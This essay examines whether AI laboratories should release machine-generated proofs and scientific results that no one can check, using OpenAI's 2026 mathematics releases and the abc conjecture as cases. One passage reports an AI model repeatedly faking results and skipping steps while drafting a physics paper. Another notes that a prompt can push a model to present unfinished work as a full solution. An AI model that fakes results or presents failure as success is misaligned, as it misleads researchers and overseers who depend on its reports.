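# Whether unverifiable machine-generated results should be released to researchers

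## What makes a machine-generated result impossible to check

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write mathematical proofs, propose molecules and materials, predict the shapes of proteins and draft research papers. Each of these is a result, meaning a claim that someone offers as knowledge. AI systems produce many results faster than people can examine them, and some may be too hard for people to examine at all. If nobody at the laboratory that owns the model can tell whether a proof is sound or a proposed drug would work, the laboratory has to decide whether to give the proof or the drug's formula to researchers elsewhere.

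On 26 October 2026, OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, announced that one of its unreleased models had written a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Physicists already trust the theory because its predictions closely match experiments, but mathematicians wanted a proof that it is mathematically sound. OpenAI gave the text only to a committee of five physicists. The committee said they "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reported. On 10 November they declared themselves satisfied. They also said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The two statements are compatible because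 people can check a proof without fully understanding it.

### Verification, understanding and mechanism

To verify a result is to establish that it is correct, which doesn't require knowing why it is correct. For example, a person can verify a padlock code from a friend by opening the lock with it, without knowing why the friend chose those digits or how the lock works.

Understanding is the ability to explain why a result holds and to use its ideas elsewhere. Suppose a diner splits a bill in proportion to each person's order. If she can explain why the shares must add up to the whole bill, and splits the rent the same way the next morning, she understands the calculation even if nobody has checked the figures. A mechanism is the causal process by which a treatment, material or method has its effect. The diner's calculation has no mechanism, because arithmetic involves no causes. A novice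 baker may know the mechanism that makes bread rise (yeast gives off gas, which lifts the dough) and still be unable to say whether an untried recipe will work or why it calls for two rises.

One of these gaps has long existed in medicine. Carter's *The Legibility Problem* gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that people have taken for over 70 years although nobody fully knows how it works. Doctors can rely on such a drug because outcome tests, such as clinical trials, show whether a treatment works without having to explain how.

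Mathematicians are less used to separating certainty from understanding. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, describes proofs as giving both the highest degree of certainty and an understanding of why their conclusions are true. A machine can now supply certainty without understanding. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) treats turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics as a contribution in its own right. Twenty-five leading mathematicians went further in an open letter quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, writing that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Someone who accepts this will see little gain in a correct proof that nobody can read, but an engineer who only needs to know whether a formula holds may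 be content with it. The disagreement over release is partly about which of these two people research is for.

### Five obstacles to checking

The most obvious obstacle is length. At ten pages of difficult mathematics a day, one reader would need about four months for the Yang–Mills manuscript. According to the hostile blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Ethan Sussman say they have a proof of the same kind, but it runs to tens of thousands of pages that nobody has checked. At that pace, twenty thousand pages would take more than five years. More readers and more time would help, but better tools help far more. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. It can establish that the conclusion follows, but people must still confirm that the formal statement means what they intended.

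According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in the same post, the written Yang–Mills proof dates from 9 September, and its formalization (the rewriting of statement and proof in Lean) ended on 16 October. Those five weeks of machine work replaced most of the reading. The formalization runs to about a million lines, and the committee mainly had to check that it corresponded to the problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a later post on the same blog, still objects that the proof establishes only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the problem expressly excludes. Specialists can settle that objection but a program can't, because it concerns the meaning of the theorem's statement, not the proof.

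Formal code may also not match the written text. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge examined an earlier OpenAI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion and found that the Lean code did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, Hindustan Times reported. Someone studying the paper would still be reading an argument that the computer had not checked.

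Even a short argument can be too difficult for an expert to follow. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read one of OpenAI's machine-written papers, on a favourite problem of his. He found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". Bad writing of this sort can be fixed. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) is an independent panel of nine academics that formed after OpenAI approached some of them for advice. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks laboratories to have their models rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements, before mathematicians have to deal with it.

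A worse case would be an argument that no person could understand, however well it was explained. At a Harvard panel in April 2026, the moderator wondered whether an AI system would someday claim to understand quantum gravity but say that people were not clever enough to follow. The physicist Matthew Schwartz replied that he expected this "sooner rather than later" (Pattison, 2026, *The ‘atomic bomb’ of AI-driven science*). That is a forecast, and it would be hard to tell a result beyond human understanding from one that is badly explained. Hiring more readers would not help with an argument that nobody could understand. In mathematics, a proof assistant might still verify it, but people would not know why it holds.

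Sometimes each result is easy enough to check, but there are too many. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, has produced 200 million structures, more than experimenters can examine. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, calls the distance between scientific output and the ability to check it the "verification gap", and suggests that it could grow between 250-fold and 30,000-fold in five years. This estimate is better evidence that the gap will grow than of how much it will grow, because it extends a trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, rather than the number of results they produce, and assumes that human checking capacity stays constant.

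Schwartz spent over 50 hours and went through 110 drafts overseeing an AI model as it wrote one physics paper, because the model repeatedly faked results and skipped steps. Those hours included steering the model as well as checking its work, but at that rate a hundred papers would take one physicist about two and a half working years. Money can pay for more checkers, and programs can do the routine checks. But wherever output grows faster than the capacity to check it, some results will go unchecked, and somebody will have to choose which ones to examine.

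A molecule or material raises a further difficulty, because someone has to make and test it to learn whether it works. In *AI's black box problem*, Malone describes the usual cycle in materials research, in which scientists propose a candidate, synthesize it, measure its properties and refine the design. Each round can take days or weeks. Money and tools have already sped up this work. In 2023 the A-Lab, an automated laboratory, carried out 355 experiments in 17 days, about 21 a day, and its researchers reported 41 new materials. Robots can't do much to speed up a test when the outcome itself is slow to appear. It takes years to observe whether a drug prevents strokes in old age, though researchers may find an early sign, such as a fall in blood pressure, to use in place of the final outcome.

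The last obstacle is access to the model, which only its owner can provide. Anyone can check a published proof without the model that wrote it, but checking a claim about how the model wrote it requires access. OpenAI said that nearly every paper in its October release came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised people to treat such claims as unverified until the company releases the model and others replicate the results. This matters for more than credit, because a reader who wants to judge the model's next result by how often its earlier results proved correct needs to know about the failures too. AGMAI therefore asks laboratories to publish the prompts, the computing cost and the number of comparable problems on which the model failed.

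### Unverified, unverifiable and opaque

A result is unverified if nobody other than the system or team that produced it has checked it. It is unverifiable if people lack the time, skill or instruments to check it. A new tool may therefore make an unverifiable result verifiable, as the formalization of very long proofs shows.

Confusing unverified results with unverifiable ones leads to bad decisions. Holding results until someone has checked them delays the unverified ones, perhaps only briefly, but suppresses the unverifiable ones indefinitely. A laboratory that mistakes an unverified result for an unverifiable one may conclude that nobody could act on it, and a competent outsider may then verify and use it within a week.

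Most of the results now in dispute are unverified rather than unverifiable. When OpenAI shared its model's attempts at ten research-level problems in February 2026, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that their correctness "is hard to establish without expert review". But experts who could review them existed, including the people who wrote the problems. The day after releasing 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. That error was checkable, since people found it within a day. Showing that a result is unverifiable is much harder, because a failed attempt to check it may reflect only the limits of those who tried.

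The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys described a related idea in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), before the present systems existed. He calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of the process that bears on whether its result is justified. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person could never know them all because of the kind of creature they are. His main example is computer simulation, which performs too many calculations too quickly for any person or group to reproduce or follow in practice. The weaker kind of opacity may go away with study. People usually mean the essential kind when they call a machine's reasoning opaque.

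Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds the definition unclear about which steps those are. If a step in a climate simulation is the whole solution of the equations for one moment in time, there are few steps and scientists can inspect the result of each, so the simulation is not opaque. If a step is a single addition, nobody can know every step, but it is doubtful that anybody needs to. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. A definition by degree suits machine-generated results, where one expert may follow half an argument and a second expert the other half. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, adds that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from any limitation in the people examining them, in which case better training for readers would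 not remove it.

A result can be verifiable even when the process that produced it is opaque. If a machine whose workings are secret prints that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can confirm this by multiplying the two numbers. Neural networks at DeepMind, an AI company, picked out patterns in the mathematics of knots, and human mathematicians then proved theorems that the patterns suggested. As Mo observes, the opacity of the networks' reasoning did not matter, because the proofs could be checked without it. Opacity becomes a serious problem when there is no independent check, as with a simulation of the climate in 2100, where the process is most of the evidence that anyone has.

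### The choices open to a laboratory

A laboratory with a result that it cannot assess has five courses open to it:

- publish the result as it stands;
- publish it with labels that state what people or programs have checked and what they have not;
- share it with a few people, such as specialists in the subject;
- hold it until someone has checked it;
- never release it.

AGMAI favours labelling mathematics that nobody yet understands. It recommends that laboratories release significant results as soon as possible and formalize the proofs as far as they can. If waiting for the formalization would delay release unacceptably, they should state plainly how much of it is done.

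OpenAI and its committee released the Yang–Mills proof in stages. The company first held the manuscript until the formalization was complete, then shared it with the five physicists, while AGMAI called for immediate release. In November the committee published the Lean code but withheld the 1,147-page manuscript. Within hours, according to *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, other groups were using AI agents to derive explanatory documents from the code and posting them publicly. According to a third post on the blog, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the committee later released the manuscript too, along with material on related theories that it had not finished assessing.

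The committee defended the delay by saying it had a responsibility to check an important claim before distributing it. That defence would be strong if the claim had stayed private, but OpenAI had already announced it, and for about a month outside specialists could read the announcement but not the proof. The five choices therefore apply to the announcement as well as the evidence, and a laboratory that withholds a proof until someone has checked it can also withhold the press release until then.

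## OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026

On 6 October 2026, three weeks before the Yang–Mills announcement, OpenAI put 722 mathematical manuscripts online for anyone to read, although most came without a computer-checked proof. This was almost the opposite of how the Yang–Mills result was handled. The release followed a month of argument between the company and mathematicians, which began with a single theorem.

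### The Navier–Stokes proof and the dispute over credit

For decades mathematicians asked whether a fluid flow that starts out smooth and obeys the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity, a point where some quantity, such as the speed, becomes infinite. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, lists the question among its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offers $1 million for the solution of each. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that a singularity can form in finite time. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at a cost of "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. They took 88 hours to find the proof, and formalizing and verifying it in Lean took another 17, Mint reported. The Clay Institute said that the problem appeared to be solved but that the proof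 still needed examination, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, of the rival AI company Anthropic, had been working on closely related questions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had started its own attempt after hearing rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem. Buckmaster asked publicly whether OpenAI had taken its direction from his and Alpöge's work, and whether private material from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, had played a part. He also alleged that the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck had pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. OpenAI replied that it had not accessed either man's data while pursuing the proof. Axios reported that OpenAI thought an indirect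 connection unlikely but said it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped to improve its models.

Readers can compare the two sets of arguments, and Altman said the approaches appeared different. But nobody outside OpenAI can examine what the model learned in training, so the question of credit may stay open even if everyone accepts the theorem. OpenAI needs mathematicians to check its results, but those who use its tools on unpublished work now have to consider whether they are helping a competitor.

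### The open letter and the unnamed problems

Soon afterwards, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published an open letter. It was titled "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, and more than 8,000 colleagues later signed it. The signatories objected to laboratories using open problems as a benchmark for new models. They warned that this could shut down lines of inquiry early without producing new techniques, questions or understanding, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). They also complained that OpenAI had announced the Navier–Stokes proof too quickly to write it up properly or cite earlier work, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

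Better checking would address only part of this concern. If an open problem is valuable for what people invent while trying to solve it, a correct machine proof does as much damage as a faulty one, and perhaps more, because a faulty proof leaves the problem open. This argument assumes that people stop working on a problem once a machine has solved it. Mathematicians often return to a solved problem to find a shorter proof or extend the method, but they can do so only if they can follow the first proof.

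Later in September OpenAI said that its model had "resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems across most areas of mathematics". It did not name the problems or say when the proofs would appear, and mathematicians complained that they could not verify the claim, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Such an announcement can harm researchers even if every proof is correct, because a doctoral student three years into an open problem could not find out whether it was on the list. On 29 September AGMAI, the independent advisory panel, published its recommendations, which included prompt publication, and OpenAI released the proofs a week later.

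### What OpenAI published and what it kept back

OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 families. Each family groups a main result with companion arguments, consequences or alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The results came from a test in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems because it had already reached the ceiling of the company's existing mathematics benchmarks. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) and solved special cases of another 27% (about 100).

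Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, which Leech and colleagues contrast with 45% from an earlier announcement. The 9% may not be the model's success rate, or comparable with the 45%, because OpenAI published only the results that it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times. The model may have solved easier problems that the company left out, while the 372 include partial solutions. It is also unclear who chose the problems. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or ran against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself, and OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s query about it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If they are right, nobody had tried some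 of the test problems before, and solving one of those is weaker evidence of the model's ability than solving a problem that had defeated people for decades.

The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of the company's chatbot, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of this computing at $100 to $1,000. The average excludes failed attempts. If each of the 4,000 attempts cost the same, the total would be $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each family published. Even $11,000 is far less than the cost of the Navier–Stokes proof, and a specialist's salary for several weeks spent refereeing a hundred-page paper could easily exceed it.

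OpenAI used one fixed procedure for most results. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), OpenAI told the model in its prompt that, even for an open problem, "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution". Such an instruction may stop a model from giving up too early, but it also discourages the model from reporting failure. A manuscript that looks finished is therefore weak evidence that the model had found a proof.

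OpenAI gave details about its procedure, but for most results the details stop at totals and averages:

| Subject | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | The approximate total | The problems that the model failed to solve |
| Computing | The average per result | A figure for each problem |
| Prompts | Those for ten results | The rest |
| The model's reasoning | Shortened summaries for ten families | The rest |
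| The model | A promise to release it responsibly | Its name, a release date and public access |

International Business Times, relying on *Scientific American*, states that OpenAI published none of the prompts, but Leech and colleagues found the prompts for ten of the proofs. On either account, outsiders lacked the model and most of the prompts.

AGMAI advised OpenAI on the release. According to Mediafax, the group said that its involvement did not validate the results and that publication was a first step towards human understanding. However, some readers took its role as an endorsement, and Engadget described the group as having confirmed the breakthroughs.

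### How much of it anyone had checked

OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers, and warned that some of the unformalized results might have faults. The number of unformalized results depends on the count used. Infobae, citing the repository, reports that about 42% of the main results are formalized in Lean. Information Age (2026), a magazine of the Australian Computer Society (ACS), puts the number at 300. Hindustan Times counts formalizations for 127 of the 372 problems (34%).

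These figures fit together if the first two count manuscripts and the third counts problems. Three hundred is 42% of 722 but 81% of 372, so the 42% can hardly be a share of the problems. The 300 formalized manuscripts could belong to 127 families if each of those families contained two or three of them, which is close to the release's average of about two manuscripts per family. About a third of the 372 problems would then have a computer-checked proof.

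Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative gave Retraction Watch another figure, saying that about half of the results had been released without full verification. If 42% were formalized, the remaining 58% is about 60 manuscripts more than half. The representative may have rounded, or may have counted as verified some results that people had checked without Lean. OpenAI has not explained which, but either way it knew that it was releasing hundreds of results whose correctness it had not fully established.

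Nobody had finished checking the formalized manuscripts either. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. This was a real concern because Anders Hansen's team had reported the mismatch between the Navier–Stokes code and paper on the day of the release. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI explained the mismatch by saying its models might have found two distinct proofs.

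Two of the best-known results show how much the evidence varied within the release. One concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. These inputs are complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The Riemann hypothesis, another of the Millennium Prize Problems, states that all the zeros except the negative even integers have a real part of exactly 1/2. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin strip at the edge of the region where they might lie, and the strip narrowed as the imaginary part grew. OpenAI's model produced a 199-page proof that no zero has a real part greater than 7/8. It follows that the number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted number by at most roughly *x* to the power 7/8.

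This result, which mathematicians call the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, had unusually good support. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function in Lean's standard library, which leaves little room for a mismatch with the intended claim, and someone outside OpenAI repeated the check. By November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* referred without reservation to two proofs of it in the release. However, OpenAI did not obtain the result by the standard procedure, and people edited the text to make it readable, according to The Free Press Journal. Its success is therefore weak evidence about the typical manuscript.

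The other result concerns the version of Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions. The problem is whether a single method can determine, for every polynomial equation, such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such method exists for whole numbers, but the version for fractions remained open. The model's 62-page argument depends on two other new results from the same release, and Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had confirmed either of them, so an expert who found no mistake in the argument still would not know whether the problem was solved.

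### The correction of 7 October

On 7 October, a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which it announced in the repository's public history. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and therefore a construction that two other papers used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

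A simplified example shows how one wrong sign can invalidate a proof and the work that relies on it. Suppose an author calculates a number as +1 when it is actually −1, then applies the theorem that every positive number has a real square root. Because −1 has no real square root, the rest of the proof fails even if its reasoning is otherwise correct. If two colleagues used that root as the side length of a square, their results fail too, although neither made a mistake.

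OpenAI withdrew the proofs, but nobody had shown that the theorems were false. An invalid argument can still reach a true conclusion, as when a pupil reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. One of the three withdrawn manuscripts, *Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds*, concerned a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize Problem. Its withdrawal returns the question to where it stood before the manuscript appeared, though someone may still repair the argument.

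OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts at the same time. It repaired proofs, corrected claims, stated hypotheses and dependencies more clearly and updated a citation, Infobae reported. Some of those faults were serious. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in Information Age that several papers had contained mistakes that invalidated their results. Such repairs are normal in research at the frontier of mathematics, as Leech and colleagues say, but a human author usually makes many of them after showing a draft to a few colleagues, before the wider field sees it.

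Reports conflict over who found the errors. According to Infobae, *Scientific American* credited outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti reports that OpenAI said it had discovered the problems in an internal audit. The difference matters for judging whether the release was wise. If outsiders found the error, publication worked as its defenders hoped, by putting the proof before people who could see what was wrong with it. If OpenAI found it, the company could have run the same audit before publishing. The folder containing the manuscript on Weil classes is dated 18 September, so OpenAI may have had more than two weeks to do so.

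Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, was not surprised that one error had spread through several manuscripts. He thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, given how sceptical mathematicians already were of AI. That policy would have prevented the embarrassment of withdrawing three papers, since none of them had a Lean proof, according to thezvi. It would also have delayed more than 400 other manuscripts, many of them probably correct. The length of the delay would have depended on how long formalization takes. OpenAI's agents needed only 17 hours for Navier–Stokes, but few results would justify that much computing power. Still, a first batch of about 300 verified papers would have kept specialists busy for months.

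### The reception among mathematicians

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a number theorist and a prominent user of Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field. He found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified, and he expected the community to take time to accept the results, Infobae reported, citing an interview in *New Scientist*. His 30 papers were not a random sample, but one verified paper is far fewer than the overall share of 42% would suggest, so the average was of little use to him. Specialists need to know which papers in their own subject a computer has checked.

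Finding those papers took work. OpenAI supplied a guide of about 40 pages, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts overwhelming. The quality of the writing also varied widely. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile viewed the papers he saw more favorably and thought they cited other authors better, according to Infobae.

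Bauerschmidt's remark describes how mathematicians normally protect their time. Well-known problems attract many false proofs from amateurs, and an expert can usually reject one from the way it is written. This method doesn't work for the October manuscripts, because a badly written one may contain a major theorem. Readers also can't safely leave the sorting to a chatbot. Lee wrote in Information Age that when she asked one of OpenAI's public models about the release, its answer described at least one of the prominent results as "a serious hallucination". Whether or not that result is correct, a model's initial response to a surprising theorem can't replace checking the proof.

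The Association for Human Mathematics, a US-based body with a reported 752 members, rejected the release altogether. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", it declared on 8 October. It denied that the release had advanced the subject, called the publication of over 700 files at once a demonstration of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, according to The Indian Express. It also accused the company of ignoring AGMAI's opening advice, which was not to test advanced problems on internal models. Members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, so their opposition was unsurprising. But their complaint about the number of files doesn't depend on the pledge. OpenAI produced each result with a few hours of computing and left outsiders to spend weeks checking it.

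The computer scientist Scott Aaronson found the complaint that nobody had asked for the manuscripts absurd. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) imagines G. H. Hardy making the same complaint to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician who sent him pages of unproved formulas in 1913. The comparison shows that a recipient can lose a great deal by throwing away unsolicited, unverified results. It is less helpful for thinking about 722 manuscripts, because Hardy could study Ramanujan's letter with a colleague in an evening.

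Other mathematicians were delighted. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a person who had proved the result on the zeta function would receive "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". Steven Strogatz of Cornell picked out a result on multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The amount of computation grows as a power of the table's size, and the model lowered the best known exponent from about 2.37 to 2.25, so doubling the size now multiplies the computation by about 4.8 instead of 5.2. Infobae reported that Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release surpassed even the Navier–Stokes proof. According to thezvi, Alpöge, who had good reason to resent OpenAI, was among those who called 6 October "obviously the most significant moment in mathematical history". Praise from a rival deserves some weight, but all these people were reacting within days to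 the papers' claims, before anyone could have read most of the papers.

OpenAI said it published the manuscripts to push the frontier of knowledge and enable further progress in mathematics. It promised to pay for workshops, conferences and special programmes on the major results, and to keep adding formalizations. Corrections appear as new versions, and the earlier versions remain public. Lee suspected commercial motives as well, since the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and may have wanted to shift attention away from Navier–Stokes. OpenAI could have had both motives, and the results could still be useful.

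Aaronson based his case for the release on what people could later do with the results. He knew of no direct practical use for any of them, but he had no doubt that, "if and when" the relevant mathematicians understood the new ideas in the papers, they would find new things to do with them, some of practical value. On this view, most of the benefit of publication comes only after somebody has explained the results. Within days of the release, Leech and colleagues could already point to a follow-up paper by others that built on the zeta result, which had the strongest verification and a text that people had edited.

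Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who had urged caution about OpenAI's account of its method, expected most of the proofs to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to Infobae, he also wanted the company to publish the thousands of problems its model had failed to solve, as open science requires. OpenAI already has the list, so publishing it would take little effort, and mathematicians would learn which of their problems the model still can't solve.

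### What happened in the following weeks

Infobae reported on 29 November that three manuscripts had been withdrawn, about 42% of the main results had been formalized and the model was not yet public. These figures were the same as in October and may have been out of date, so the report is not good evidence that readers had found no more errors. It does suggest that OpenAI had still not given outsiders the means to test its claims about how the model worked.

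On 26 October, along with the Yang–Mills claim, the company announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the space that a very thin needle sweeps out as it turns, in any number of dimensions. It also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. Hindustan Times reported that the company released the model's output for both results immediately so that experts could start working out what they meant. The company sent only the Yang–Mills manuscript to a committee first.

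Alpöge chose another way to publish when he announced on 20 November that he had found a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis with Claude, Anthropic's model. Claude's attempts at a readable text came to more than 250,000 pages, which would take one person 68 years to read at ten pages a day. Alpöge thought it inappropriate to post such an unreadable text, so he published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, which he said contained a formal verification. Quanta Magazine reported the claim the same day, before anyone had independently confirmed that the code worked. Lean experts expected to know within hours, and the magazine wrote that if they confirmed the proof, mathematicians would probably accept it before anybody fully understood it.

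## The argument that results nobody can check are harmless

Lean experts needed only a day to examine Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organisation, the non-profit that develops the language, said it had run the code through Lean's checker and had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The result is therefore verified, although no person yet understands it.

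Many results have no such checker. Suppose a model proposes a theory of ageing, and biologists can neither follow the reasoning nor think of an experiment that would settle whether it is right. The laboratory might decide that it can safely publish the theory, because nobody will be in a position to use it. The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A result does harm only if someone acts on it.
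2. People act only on results that they can verify.
3. Nobody can verify this result.
4. Therefore releasing it is harmless.

This argument is a reconstruction, although parts of it have been published in support of other conclusions. Carter writes that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed", which is close to the claim that people act only on what they can verify. But he warns that society may lose the benefits of such discoveries, and he wants people to build tools that translate them. The idea that harm requires action also resembles the reasoning behind an older proposal for an "oracle AI" that would answer questions but never act. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes such a system as appearing more benign than an AI that pursues goals in the world. Unlike that proposal, which limits what the machine does, the harmlessness argument depends on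 what people do with the results.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to say which premise is false.

### The abc conjecture

The best example in support of the argument comes from a human mathematician. Take two whole numbers *a* and *b* with no common factor, and let *c* be their sum. Let *d* be the product of the primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*, using each prime once. For 4 + 11 = 15, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 11, so *d* is 330, far larger than *c*. For 1 + 8 = 9, the primes are only 2 and 3, so *d* is 6, which is smaller than *c*. The abc conjecture is that *c* seldom exceeds *d* by much. More exactly, for any power greater than 1, such as 1.01, only finitely many sums have a *c* larger than *d* raised to that power. Many important statements about whole numbers would follow from the conjecture.

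In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released four papers in which he claimed to prove the conjecture using inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), which he had built alone over more than a decade. The papers ran to over 700 pages, introduced many new terms and relied on a great deal of his earlier work. According to Spektrum's *Streit unter Mathematikern*, pages of cryptic definitions led to very short proofs, which stated that the claim followed from the definitions. Project LANA (2026), an international group trying to examine the theory with Lean, recounts that many outside experts could not tell which parts they would need to check to be sure of the whole.

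Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist at Bonn, and Jakob Stix of Frankfurt spent several days with Mochizuki in Kyoto in March 2018. They concluded that the proof had a serious gap in the third paper, between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12, where Mochizuki derives the inequality that leads to the conjecture. Mochizuki replied that they had simplified the theory by treating some objects as identical when it has to keep them apart. His institute's journal accepted the papers in 2020 and published them in 2021. He was its editor in chief, but the other editors said he had taken no part in the decision, according to *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* (2020).

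Publication of Mochizuki's proof changed few minds. Woit's *ABC is Still a Conjecture*, a blog post by a firm critic, says mathematicians lost interest after 2018, leaving a small circle of believers in Kyoto and Nottingham. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* also reports that much of the field ignores the theory and regards the conjecture as open. Mochizuki's colleagues have continued to develop the theory, and a few other mathematicians have tried to reformulate it. The most ambitious outside use was by a self-taught author who claimed to have used Mochizuki's work to shorten one of the subject's most complex proofs to a single page. Otherwise, people who could not verify the proof did not build on it, as the argument predicts.

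Mathematicians did spend time on the claimed proof of the abc conjecture. Refereeing took seven and a half years, according to NHK's *数学「ABC予想」新たな証明理論の研究発展させる論文に賞創設* (2023). Mathematicians also held workshops on the theory behind the proof in Kyoto, Beijing and Oxford. In 2023 the founder of a Japanese internet company offered $1 million for the first paper to show an essential flaw in the theory, plus annual prizes of up to $100,000 for papers that developed it further.

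LANA began its preparations in the same year and now has somewhat more than ten members. It held five intensive bootcamps between February 2025 and February 2026. If each lasted five days, as the last one did, and the five core members attended them all, they spent a combined 125 working days there, not counting online meetings or anyone else's time. By July 2026 LANA had narrowed the dispute to whether two constructions give the same answer. The papers do not clearly explain why two calculations of one quantity must agree, according to ZEN Mathematics Center's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026). LANA has not decided whether this is a real gap or a failure of its own understanding, and it suspends judgment on whether Mochizuki has proved the conjecture.

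Mochizuki has started a separate attempt to formalize the theory. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) presents Lean as a means of communication as well as verification. Mochizuki and LANA now exchange fragments of code. Fourteen years after the release, specialists are still working out exactly what they disagree about.

### Costs that arise before anyone applies the result

A defender of the argument could count reading a proof as acting on it, which would preserve the claim that a result does harm only through action. But "act" has to mean the same thing in both premises, so the claim that people act only on what they can verify would then be false. Mathematicians spent years reading Mochizuki's papers to find out whether they could verify them.

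Most of Mochizuki's readers chose to read his papers, and everyone else could easily ignore them. Ignoring results takes more time when they arrive in bulk, as they did in OpenAI's October release. If a thousand specialists each spend an hour deciding that a manuscript is not worth reading, together they lose a thousand hours, about half of one person's working year.

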